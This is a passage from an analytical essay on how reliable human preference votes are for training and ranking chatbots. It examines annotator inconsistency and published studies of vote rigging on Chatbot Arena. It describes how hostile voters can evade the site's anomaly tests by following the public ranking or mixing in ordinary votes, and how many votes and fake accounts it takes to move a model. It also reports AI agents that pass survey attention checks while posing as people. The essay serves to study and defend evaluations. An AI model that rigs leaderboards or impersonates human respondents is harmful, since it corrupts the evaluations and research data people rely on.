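The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the appendix. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators, counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful", and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine them.

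Even 17 changed verdicts are weak evidence about quality. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64% of them to fall at the three middle levels of harm, where a small shift in the average can change the verdict. Splitting annotators into strict and lenient halves would probably change the verdicts on many of the same prompts. There is no gold standard for these verdicts, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether filtering would produce a better reward model is still an open question.

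### Noise, averaging and inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several objections to their view, including that statisticians can already handle unstable answers by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model, such as a separate noise level for each annotator or item. They accept this for weak preferences. If someone picks response A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on that. But they argue that developers should discard non-attitudes and ask a better question when a preference is constructed, and that a single noise term doesn't distinguish the two. They also concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical answers, so a developer would have to judge which was which from the content, as the researchers did with the 44 cases.

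Averaging over many annotators cancels random errors but not systematic ones, and the three reworded pairs offer an example of each. On two requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences nearly cancelled out, leaving group averages of 48.2 and 49.3. On the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If the wording caused that gap, adding annotators would not close it. The gap might also mean that the two prompts are not quite equivalent. A single researcher judged that they were, and the paper recommends independent validation.

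Critics could also blame inattention. The paper argues that inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content in ways that random clicking would not produce. The checks in PluriHarms were reasonable. Li and colleagues hid three prompts that told annotators which range to answer in, and excluded the eight people who failed any. The remaining 100 gave clearly harmful prompts an average of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7, so they can't have been clicking at random throughout. But the session took a median of 65 minutes, and someone could pass all three checks and still skim many of the 150 prompts. The four measurement artifacts in PRISM, where people gave middling or high scores to a response that only repeated the prompt, look like similar lapses in attention.

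### Choices that people forget making

All of this evidence concerns ratings, whereas a preference label records a choice. Someone who rates two responses 80 and 60 today and 60 and 40 tomorrow has lowered both scores by 20 points but would presumably choose the same response each time. Choices can also conflict with ratings. In experiments from 1971, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people sometimes chose one option but gave the other a higher number. The rates from PRISM and PluriHarms therefore don't measure how often voters would reverse a choice.

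Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would report a swap in their recorded choice, but did not ask anyone to choose twice. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of chatbot responses and explained each choice on the next page. On four trials per person, that page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

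Wu reads this as evidence that annotators construct their preferences during the task. It may also show that people quickly forget unfamiliar text and trust what a website tells them. The page displayed only one response, so participants could not compare it with the one they had chosen. Some of their explanations matched their original choice even though they hadn't reported a swap, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Participants who missed a swap might still choose the same response if they saw the pair again.

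The experiment weakens the case for Zhao and colleagues' proposal to ask voters for written reasons. Wu's participants wrote explanations for choices they had not made, and these were indistinguishable in length and timing from their explanations for real choices. A sensible reason is therefore poor evidence that the vote records what the person wanted, even when the person is sincere.

### What a second answer tells an auditor

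Unstable preferences undermine the calculation that seemed to separate careless from hostile votes. In that example, 50 of the 1,000 voters changed their answers when they saw the pair again, and the auditor doubled that number to get the correct figure of 100 careless voters.

Suppose instead that one in ten of the 850 sincere voters also changes sides, an illustrative figure. That adds 85 changes, for a total of 135, so the auditor, reasoning as before, estimates that there are 270 careless voters. Half of them, or 135, should have voted for the plainly wrong response to the planted question. It received only 100 votes, so the estimated number of hostile voters is minus 35. The auditor could at least see from this impossible answer that an assumption had failed. If a smaller share of sincere voters changed sides, the estimate would be wrong but believable.

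A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of carelessness and no evidence of hostility. A hostile voter following a plan can give the same answer every time, so removing inconsistent voters would tend to raise the share of hostile voters among those who remain. There is also no obvious cutoff for removing them, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied smoothly across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones. They also found that demographics, politics and personality predicted almost none of it. Repeated items are still useful for monitoring paid workers, which a later section covers.

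Consistent answers can also hide disagreement about what the question means. Suppose a man writes that he has lost his job and is frightened, and annotators must pick the more helpful of two responses. One lists the benefits he can claim, and the other is warm and reassuring. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean practical will pick the list today and again next month. Another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive will pick the reassurance just as reliably. The two may still agree about what each response does well. Psychologists use the term measurement non-invariance for cases like this, where the same question measures different things in different people.

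Repeating the question can't detect this, because each annotator answers consistently. Researchers can interview annotators about how they understood the instructions, or test whether particular items behave differently across groups of people. Both methods require knowing something about the annotators, which is difficult with Chatbot Arena's voters, who each decide for themselves what "better" means. Asking people in advance what they care about may not help much. Kirk and colleagues had participants say which qualities mattered to them in a chatbot, then asked after each conversation why they had preferred the winning model. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated, though the researchers suggest the design of the task may be part of the reason.

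People may still know when a preference is strong. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked this in HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset whose annotators choose between two responses and rate the strength of their preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong). For each pair with at least three judgments, the researchers set one annotator's judgment aside. If the other annotators had all chosen the same response, the researchers averaged their reported strengths and checked whether the remaining annotator had chosen that response too. That annotator agreed 96.35% of the time when the average strength was 1.5 or less (3,236 judgments) and 100% of the time when it was higher (3,929 judgments).

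Those rates apply only to pairs on which the other annotators were already unanimous, so they don't measure agreement on contested pairs. Perfect agreement over thousands of human judgments is also suspicious, because it would follow automatically if Nvidia had kept only pairs on which annotators' scores lay within two points of each other, on a scale running from 3 for one response to −3 for the other. An average above 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and any vote for the other response would be more than two points away from that. The difference of 3.65 percentage points suggests that stated strength carries some information, but Khorasani and colleagues caution that it doesn't make the strengths reliable as probabilities. The check also compares different people, so it can't show whether someone with a strong preference would repeat it. Chatbot Arena could not copy the method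 simply by asking voters how strongly they feel, because the method needs at least three judgments of the same pair and the site usually has one.

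## Looking for abnormal voters on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena rarely gets two votes on the same pair of responses, but it gets many votes on the same pair of models. If one model has beaten another in 90% of their past battles, a single vote for the usual loser is weak evidence of dishonesty, since one in ten votes goes that way. Far fewer people vote for the usual loser repeatedly. A platform can therefore look for suspicious patterns in a person's votes even when it can't verify each vote, provided the person votes often enough and dishonest voters vote differently from most people.

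### Comparing a voter with past voters

Chiang and colleagues described a test of this kind, which treats each IP address as one user. When a user votes, the software looks up the past votes on the same two models, whatever the prompts were, and calculates

p = (1 + past votes at least as favorable to model 2) / (1 + all past votes on the pair)

where model 2 is whichever of the two comes second in the site's list. The result is a p-value, the probability that an ordinary voter would favor model 2 at least this much. If model 2 has won 100 of 999 past battles, a new vote for it has a p-value of 101/1,000, or about 0.10.

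One such vote is unremarkable, so the software combines all of a user's p-values with a formula from the statistician Ronald Fisher:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_j)

Small p-values make M large. The software checks M at five randomly chosen points in the user's first 100 votes and flags the user if M exceeds a threshold at any of them. With an intended false-alarm rate of 10%, or 2% per check, the threshold after ten votes is 35.0. In the example, each vote for model 2 adds 4.6 to M. Seven such votes out of ten bring M to 32.1, which is below the threshold, and eight bring it to 36.7, which flags the user.

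The other votes in the example, for model 1, add nothing. Every past vote was at least as favorable to model 2 as a vote for model 1 is, so a vote for model 1 always has a p-value of 1, whose logarithm is zero. As printed, the formula therefore detects an upset only when the underdog is listed second.

The test also cannot detect abnormal voting between evenly matched models. Leaving ties aside, if two models win equally often, a vote for model 2 has a p-value of 0.5 and adds 1.4 to M, while the threshold is always higher than 2 per vote. So someone could choose model 2 a hundred times in a row without setting off the test. Chatbot Arena arranged more battles between models of similar strength because their order was the least certain, and these battles have the most effect on which of two neighboring models ranks higher.

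Most visitors cast too few votes for the test to be useful. The average user had cast fewer than three votes by January 2024, and someone who stops after three has about a one-in-seven chance of reaching any of the five checks.

The comparison also assumes that sincere new voters resemble past voters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which uses the site's votes, describes the site's public as large and changing. Its title suggests that people are also getting pickier, so old votes may be a poor guide to new ones. The site changes too. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena, as the site is now called, in May 2026 it began counting votes from people who had come to chat with one model but were shown a battle between two. These voters tended to favour the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the conversation.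 The site corrects its scores for both biases, but someone comparing these voters with earlier ones could mistake the effects of a change in the website for a change in the voters.

### Fifty users sorted by hand

To check their test, Chiang and colleagues needed users already known to be abnormal. They hand-picked 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times or garbled text. They then drew 25 normal users at random from those with at least 50 votes and read their prompts to make sure nothing looked odd. With the intended false-alarm rate set at 10%, the results were as follows.

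| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users | 13 | 12 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 |

The paper calls the method effective and cites a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60–70%. These figures appear to be mislabelled. They are close to the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14, or 93%) and the share of other users who were normal (24 of 36, or 67%). The test caught 13 of the 25 anomalous users, a true positive rate of 52%, and left 24 of the 25 normal users unflagged, a true negative rate of 96%.

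The difference matters because half of the users in this trial were anomalous, and the share on the site is presumably much lower. If 200 of 10,000 users were anomalous, the test would, at the same rates, flag 104 of them along with 392 normal users, so about four in five of the flagged users would be normal. This is a rough estimate, because one false alarm among 25 people is compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from 0.1% to 20%.

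It is also unclear what the 25 anomalous users represent. The researchers chose them for their prompts, and a person who types "hi" a hundred times might be bored, running a script or curious about how chatbots greet people. The paper offers no evidence that any of them voted dishonestly. A hostile voter who asked sensible questions could have been among the 25 normal users. There is therefore no gold standard for detecting manipulation, just as there is none for the votes. Chiang and colleagues could only measure how well their test found users who looked abnormal to them, and it missed nearly half. They explain that the missed users did not always behave abnormally. They also tried more rigorous versions of the test, but these were not sensitive enough.

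### How many votes it takes to move a model

Two papers at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning estimated how much hostile voting a detector would have to find. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) added simulated hostile votes to about 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena and recalculated the ranking as it went. (This is a different group from Huang, Shen and colleagues, who removed votes from the ranking.) *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) ran similar simulations with a different strategy. Neither group cast hostile votes on the live site, and both had warned its operators in 2024. Both showed that voters can often work out the hidden model names, which this kind of manipulation requires them to do.

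Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested how many votes it would take to change the rankings of the top five models and five near the bottom. They write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, and this was true for 14 of the 16 one-place moves. A thousand votes was about 0.06% of the total. Near the bottom, where each model started with at most about 5,000 votes, a one-place move took between 126 and 259. Among the top five, it took between 163 and 3,125. The highest number was for moving GPT-4o from third place to fourth, probably in part because it already had 77,509 votes. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127.

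Min and colleagues report that hundreds of votes can be enough to raise a model. In their main experiments, they added 20,000 votes, about 1.2% of the total, and raised models by about ten places on average. Many of these models were in the middle of the leaderboard.

The two papers count votes differently. Huang, Nasr and colleagues count only votes cast when the targeted model appears, and each model appears in few battles. In their simulation, the 557 votes that pushed the top model down one place came from about 35,000 conversations. Min and colleagues count votes in every battle, so the figure to compare with their hundreds of votes is the other paper's tens of thousands of conversations, not its hundreds of votes.

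Holding 35,000 conversations and ending most of them without a vote would leave evidence, and Huang, Nasr and colleagues recommend that sites track conversations as well as votes. The strategy in the other paper would leave less evidence, and it would be harder to trace because the Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so every vote has some effect on every model. An auditor who noticed a model rising in the rankings and inspected only that model's battles could miss many of the votes responsible.

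### Testing whether a voter is normal

Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose their own test for finding hostile voters. It starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the test tries to reject, which is that the user is a normal voter. A normal voter here is someone whose votes are independent draws from the preferences that the site has estimated from past votes. The software works out how probable each of the user's votes would be for such a voter and multiplies the probabilities together to get L, the likelihood of the whole series. It then calculates

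T = −2 ln L

T is larger when the series of votes is less likely. To judge whether a user's T is abnormally large, the software simulates many normal voters who cast the same number of votes and calculates T for each. The p-value is the share of simulated voters whose T is at least as large as the user's. If it is below 1%, the site rejects the null hypothesis and treats the user as abnormal.

Suppose a user votes in 20 battles, and in each one normal voters pick the stronger model 75% of the time. A vote for the stronger model adds 0.58 to T, and a vote for the weaker one adds 2.77. A typical voter picks the weaker model five times, for a T of 22.5. Someone who picks it 11 times has a T of 35.7, which only 0.4% of normal voters would reach, so the test flags them. The test would not flag someone who picks it ten times, because 1.4% of normal voters pick it at least that often.

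This test counts upsets in either direction, which improves on the formula in Chiang and colleagues. But votes on close pairs still do little to distinguish abnormal voters from normal ones, because when normal voters are evenly split, either choice adds the same 1.4 to T. The test also cannot flag anyone after only three votes. In the example, even someone who votes for the weaker model all three times has a p-value of 1.6%, which is not low enough. After 20 votes, a careless voter flipping a coin would be flagged only 41% of the time.

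The 1% threshold limits mistakes to one sincere voter in a hundred among the simulated voters, who all have the same average preferences. But a real person who likes terse answers and sincerely preferred the weaker model in half of these battles would be flagged as often as the coin flipper, 41% of the time. Such people may be common, since the most active users in Gârbacea and colleagues' study had rankings that matched the overall one only loosely.

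A deeper limit of this test is that it measures only how far a user's votes are from typical, and anyone can work out what is typical. Chatbot Arena publishes the models' scores, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts any two scores into the expected split of public votes between those models. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that their test could catch simulated hostile voters who chose at random whenever the targeted model was absent, but that voters who followed the public ranking in those battles easily avoided detection.

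Min and colleagues got similar results when they tried the test. It caught some hostile voters, but when those voters mixed in a minority of ordinary votes, detection accuracy fell to 20% and the targeted model still kept at least 85% of its rise. One of their strategies was hard to detect even without the ordinary votes. They also tried suspending users who gave the same response many times in a row. This removed 80% of the rise under one crude strategy but would not affect anyone whose votes varied.

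### Publishing slightly wrong scores

Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a way to detect hostile voters who hide by copying the public ranking. The site would keep the true scores private and add random noise to the scores it publishes. Sincere voters judge the responses in front of them, so their votes should still fit the true scores, while voters who copy the published ranking would also copy its errors.

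The site knows both sets of scores, so it can ask which of them fits a user's votes better:

likelihood ratio = P(votes, if the user follows the published scores) / P(votes, if the user is sincere)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that when there are only two possibilities and both are fully specified, no test with the same false-alarm rate catches more abnormal voters than one based on the likelihood ratio.

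Suppose model A's true score is 0.4 higher than model B's, so sincere voters choose A 60% of the time. The site publishes scores that put B ahead by 0.2, and someone who follows them chooses A only 45% of the time. Each vote for B multiplies the likelihood ratio of following the published scores to voting sincerely by 1.37, and each vote for A multiplies it by 0.75. For someone who follows the published scores, the ratio would take about 100 votes on this pair, on average, to reach 100 to 1. Larger errors in the published scores would expose them sooner, and votes on other pairs would count too.

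In this example, the site catches the hostile voter by publishing a ranking that puts the worse model above the better one. Huang, Nasr and colleagues measured this distortion as the average number of places the noise moved a model. More noise made hostile voters easier to detect, but large amounts significantly changed the ranking. The top models are often so close together that even a little noise could swap them, and most people visit the site to see the order at the top.

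Adding noise would also make the site less transparent. The site could not release all its votes, because anyone who had them could calculate the true scores. Outsiders would then be unable to check the ranking, and the operators could attribute any suspicious position to the noise.

### Discarding votes against the expected winner

Min and colleagues considered a defense in which the site uses the existing scores to predict each model's chance of winning before it counts a new vote. If one model's chance is above a threshold but the other model wins, the site discards the vote. This defense doesn't need to identify users, so it would work the same way however many accounts a hostile voter had.

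The researchers tried thresholds from 90% down to 70%. At 90%, their two main strategies still raised the targeted model by ten and nine places. At 70%, the strictest setting, they raised it by six and seven. The filter worked better against simpler strategies, which gained one to four places at 70%. It could not stop the stronger ones because it never discards a vote for the expected winner, or any vote in a battle where neither model has more than a 70% chance of winning.

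The filter also throws out sincere votes. If 75% of sincere voters prefer A to B, a 70% threshold discards every new vote from the other 25%. Suppose the site starts with 1,000 votes that split 750 to 250 and collects another 1,000 that split the same way. It counts the 750 new votes for A and none of those for B, so A appears to win 86% of the time. The gap between their scores grows from 1.1 to 1.8, although nobody's preferences have changed. If A had won 69% of the first 1,000 votes, the filter would not have applied to this pair.

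Filtering out upsets would make early scoring mistakes hard to correct. When a model's first score is too low, sincere votes for it over higher-rated models look like upsets, and the filter would discard the votes that should raise its score. The two votes that Huang, Shen and colleagues removed to change the top-ranked model were also upsets, and both may have been sincere.

### What the site would have noticed

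In a note in their paper, Huang, Nasr and colleagues write that Chatbot Arena was "not aware of any attempts" to manipulate the ranking. Three of the 13 authors had also written the Chatbot Arena paper, so the statement probably comes from people who could see the voting records. Those three also had an interest in the site's reputation, though they helped publish a detailed account of its weaknesses.

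The statement is more reassuring if the site was likely to notice an attempt. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody has tried. Learning that the site has noticed no attempts lowers that chance to 11% if the site would notice half of all attempts, but only to 18% if it would notice one in ten.

At the time, the site had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and some detection of malicious users. These should have revealed a clumsy attempt, such as a flood of votes from one address, although the bot protection did not stop the program that Zhao and colleagues used to vote on the site. A few hundred votes from people who otherwise voted normally would have been much harder to detect, for the reasons the paper gives. The statement is therefore decent evidence that nobody had made a large, careless attempt, but weak evidence about careful ones.

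Betting has since given people another reason to try to manipulate the votes. In August 2025, bettors traded around $20 million on AI prediction markets, according to Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025). One popular bet was on which company would have the best model at the end of the month. One trader, who made $10,000 in a few hours after noticing that others had misread a ranking site, used Chatbot Arena's ranking as one of his main sources. The article doesn't report any vote manipulation, but it shows that people with no connection to any model can profit when the rankings change.

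The operators have meanwhile published less about how they protect the votes. In LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, now out of date, they answered a question about security by naming Sybil attacks, in which one person acts through many accounts, as a particular concern and saying they planned to add statistical methods and optional logins. They also promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025. The policy as updated that September (LMArena, 2025) omits the security answer and says only that the operators release a fraction of their data. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is the same in both respects, but still says that anyone can audit the ranking using the public data. An outsider with a fraction of the votes can run the site's ranking code but can't look for hostile votes in the rest.

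Arena later introduced some of the planned statistical methods. On September 17, 2025, it announced a filter that removes votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". The announcement describes these users as voting arbitrarily rather than based on the quality of the responses, which sounds like careless rather than hostile voting. In January 2026, the operators began applying their vote filters more consistently and reported that the rankings hardly changed. This could mean either that there were few bad votes to remove or that the filters missed them.

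The changelog records no case of manipulation between August 2025 and October 2026. The September entry doesn't describe the test behind the new filter or give its threshold or the number of votes removed. Without those details and the removed votes themselves, an outsider can't tell whether the filter removes votes from careless voters or from people with unusual tastes.

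## Many accounts for one person, and accounts with no person

A filter for "anomalous voting patterns" has to link votes from the same voter. Suppose one voter in a thousand is hostile and picks a certain model in every battle, while sincere voters pick it in half of its battles. If one account votes for the model ten times out of ten, that record is 1,024 times as probable for a hostile voter as for a sincere one, because each vote doubles the ratio, and the account has about a 50% chance of being hostile. If ten accounts each vote for the model once, each vote is only twice as probable for a hostile voter, and each account has a 0.2% chance of being hostile.

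The auditor can still look at the model's total, but has to know what total to expect. Suppose the model wins 600 of 1,000 votes. That would be suspicious if it had won half its battles against similar opponents for a year, but a model released last week has no record to compare. The result could mean that 60% of sincere voters prefer it, or that 800 sincere votes split evenly and 200 hostile votes all went to it.

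An auditor could tell these explanations apart if votes were linked to accounts. Suppose 1,000 votes come from 100 accounts with ten votes each. If everyone is sincere and the model wins 60% of the time, an account has a 0.6% chance of favoring it all ten times, so the auditor should find one such account at most. If 20 accounts are hostile, the auditor will find about 20. But if the votes come from 1,000 accounts with one vote each, the auditor will see 600 accounts that chose the model and 400 that didn't under either explanation. Real voters vary more than this, and a few sincere people will prefer one model's style nearly every time, but 20 accounts in 100 that always chose the same model would still be worth investigating.

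### Why separate accounts don't prove separate people

In a Sybil attack, one person votes from many accounts, which hides the link between the votes. The name comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which is about peer-to-peer networks. In these networks, computers that don't know one another share jobs such as storing copies of a file. Five copies protect the file only if they are on five different machines, and a computer that communicates with the others only through messages can't tell whether they are.

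Douceur argues that a computer has three ways to find out whether other identities belong to separate machines. It can rely on a trusted agency, test them itself, or accept the word of those it has already admitted. The test must be a task that one machine could not do while posing as two, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But a machine with ten times the power of the weakest honest one can pass as ten machines, and unless all the machines are tested at the same time, one machine can pass repeatedly under new names.

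A voting site that requires a puzzle to open an account can't make the puzzle longer than honest visitors will tolerate. If that limit is two minutes, someone who spends eight hours on puzzles can open 240 accounts. To prevent this, the site would have to test all its visitors in the same two minutes. Vouching doesn't help much either, because if a newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, a person who controls three accounts can admit as many more as they like.

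The remaining option is a trusted agency, which may be less visible than a passport office. A site that counts each IP address as one user, as Chiang and colleagues did, relies on the organizations that assign addresses. Douceur warned that changes made for other reasons can undermine this kind of check, citing a proposed privacy feature that would loosen central control over addresses.

Douceur's proofs concern computers in an idealized network. With people, it helps that each has only one body, but someone still has to check that each account belongs to a different person. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, but notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. In practice, this takes manual or in-person checks, which are slow and costly, and the certifying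 agency must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### Cheap names and distrust of newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled what happens when people can shed a bad reputation by changing their names. Strangers meet in pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

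When names are permanent, everyone can see that a player cheated and punish them in the next round. The cheat gains one point in the first round, by getting 2 instead of 1, but loses two in the next, by getting −1 instead of 1. A player with at least a 50% chance of being in the next round therefore gains nothing on average by cheating. If players can change names freely, the cheat returns as a newcomer, keeps the extra point and cheats again.

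The other players can protect themselves by treating all newcomers badly for a while, which makes switching to a new name less attractive. Friedman and Resnick prove that if players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation. But this treatment also hurts honest newcomers. One of the paper's examples is an online support group for parents of premature babies, where someone claiming to be a 15-year-old called Kim deceived the members for months. Afterwards the group asked people to prove that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

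A voting site could give newcomers' votes little weight until they had built up a history. But few Chatbot Arena visitors vote often enough to build one, so this would discount most of the sincere votes along with the hostile ones, and a patient hostile voter could still build one. Friedman and Resnick's players can also see who cheated, whereas the site's operators can see only whose votes were unusual, so a voter could earn a good reputation just by voting like everyone else.

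### When software takes the survey

An account may also have no person behind it, or a person who lets a chatbot do the work. Using a chatbot saves paid annotators time. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 sample from Prolific, a company that sells access to survey participants, in which 34.3% reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use in text-heavy crowd work at close to a third. Both figures concern written answers, and people may be less tempted to use AI when feedback takes a single click.

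Westwood tested whether software could complete entire surveys on its own. His program, which used OpenAI's o4-mini, passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It was slightly detectable because it named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. He concludes that a coherent answer is no longer evidence of a human respondent. The experiment didn't measure how much software is already taking surveys.

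In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people who took a survey in person and to several AI agents. Some of the tests would have misidentified real people as software, because more than 16% of the in-person group failed them. Five worked well, including an analysis of typing rhythm, a question that demanded implausibly broad knowledge, and instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of the five, while every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one.

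The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms, with between 76 and 205 respondents on each. The share who failed at least one test ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that supplied the workers for the Reddit study. Those who failed may include people as well as software, because a person who looks up an answer or pastes it in can also fail, and the researchers did not watch the online respondents as they had watched the in-person group.

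A study that Prolific funded produced much lower numbers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Andrew Gordon, the lead author and a Prolific employee, thinks most of the flagged responses came from the kind of crude scripts that have existed for decades, because chatbots gave much better answers when his team tested them.

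The gap between the two studies has several possible causes. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues counted anyone who failed any of five tests, whereas Prolific used a single tool of its own and surveyed people with high approval ratings. In a trial, that tool correctly classified 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the answer and hasn't let outsiders examine the tool, so they can't verify the results. Both studies found by far the highest rate on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

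In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue that completing one survey is much easier than staying undetected in a panel. Companies such as Prolific keep lasting records of their participants, check their devices and compare their behavior across many surveys. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another has advised the company. The argument is still reasonable, and it fits the low failure rate that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found on Prolific. But it depends on lasting identities, so it doesn't apply to a site where anyone can vote and leave.

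Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also commissioned an AI agent from someone who knew the tests fully. The four tests it attempted never caught it, but it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. The researchers conclude that nobody would profit from using it. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are less reassured because AI agents have been getting cheaper quickly.

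The comparison with $1 matters even less for preference labels, because a hostile voter is trying to change the ranking, not earn the payment, and one vote takes much less work than a whole survey. Detection is also harder, because the most effective test examined typing, and an annotator who only has to click on one of two ready-made responses may type nothing. Chatbot Arena has an advantage here because its visitors type their own prompts.

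### Putting a price on votes

A site that can't prevent false accounts can make them expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues write the cost of manipulating a ranking as

cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + preparation

The number of accounts needed is the number of actions (conversations or votes) divided by the maximum the site allows per account, rounded up. For a site with no defenses, the researchers estimate the total cost at about $440, nearly all of it for preparation. This figure does not apply to Chatbot Arena, which already had some defenses.

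This example uses invented round numbers and leaves out preparation. Someone needs 10,000 actions, and an account costs $1. With no limit on use, one account is enough. With a limit of 100 actions per account, they need 100 accounts, which cost $100. If the site also requires a login tied to a phone number, and that raises the price of an account to $5, the accounts cost $500. A CAPTCHA, a short test meant to tell people from software, brings the total to $600 if every action requires one and each costs a cent to solve. Lowering the limit to ten actions per account would raise the total to $5,100.

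This costs honest visitors little, since most already have a phone number. But a low limit on an account's total votes gives the auditor less evidence. In the opening example, the odds can never exceed 1,024 to 1 with a limit of ten votes, or 8 to 1 with a limit of three. A daily limit avoids this problem because it slows the voter down while letting the account's history keep growing. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest users' behavior, for example by setting it at their median number of actions, though this would constrain nearly half of them.

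They also suggest rejecting or discounting prompts that someone has used before. They estimate this would cost a hostile voter about $2.20 per action, or $22,000 for 10,000 actions, far more than in the other cases. The rule would also discount the votes of sincere people who ask a common question or type "hello".

CAPTCHAs look weaker in practice than in the formula. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific, which advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants". On a page with an open-ended question, 45% of participants copied or pasted text. Some may have had innocent reasons, but the researchers thought some answers were obviously a chatbot's. They added two CAPTCHA checkpoints to the main study, and only 0.2% of participants failed to get past them, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM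 Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), an earlier version of the paper. A real person can tick the box, pass the identity check and then give the question to a chatbot.

People also buy and sell accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman found Facebook posts in which people traded Mechanical Turk worker IDs. He also found that respondents who look like bots are often people in other countries who know little English and want the money. Checks designed to detect software won't catch them, since they are human.

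Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that it would be almost impossible to stop someone with enough money to hire many real people to vote, since each of them would have a separate phone number and could solve the CAPTCHA. The defenses can therefore only make manipulation more expensive, and whether that is enough depends on how much a changed ranking is worth. People now bet on which company has the best model, so a cost of $5,100 might not deter everyone.

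### Proving one person without a name

Friedman and Resnick proposed once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, which keep people accountable without revealing who they are. A trusted provider gives each person a single certificate for each community. The certificate is unrelated to their real name, and they can't replace it. Somebody banned from a support group couldn't return under a new name, but the other members would never learn who they were. Similar tools proposed more recently are called personhood credentials.

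A cryptographic blind signature can keep the provider from learning which certificate belongs to whom. The provider checks a person's passport, records that they have received their certificate for this community, and signs the digital certificate without being able to read it. This is like signing through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. When the person later shows the certificate to the site, the site can confirm the signature without learning their name, and the provider can't recognize the certificate as the one it signed for them.

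Ford and Strauss, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They blame the lack of accountability online mostly on disposable identities, and less on anonymity itself. They propose handing out pseudonyms at in-person events they call pseudonym parties. Because a person can't be in two places at once, this meets Douceur's demand for a simultaneous test, at least if the events happen at the same time.

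Such a credential would let an auditor link one person's votes again. Someone who wanted to vote for a model ten times would leave ten votes under one pseudonym, and the odds of 1,024 to 1 would apply again. The auditor still couldn't tell whether any of the votes was honest, and the person could sell the credential or accept money for using it. The credential also wouldn't guarantee that the person had read the responses rather than asking a chatbot to choose.

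### What checks cost honest voters

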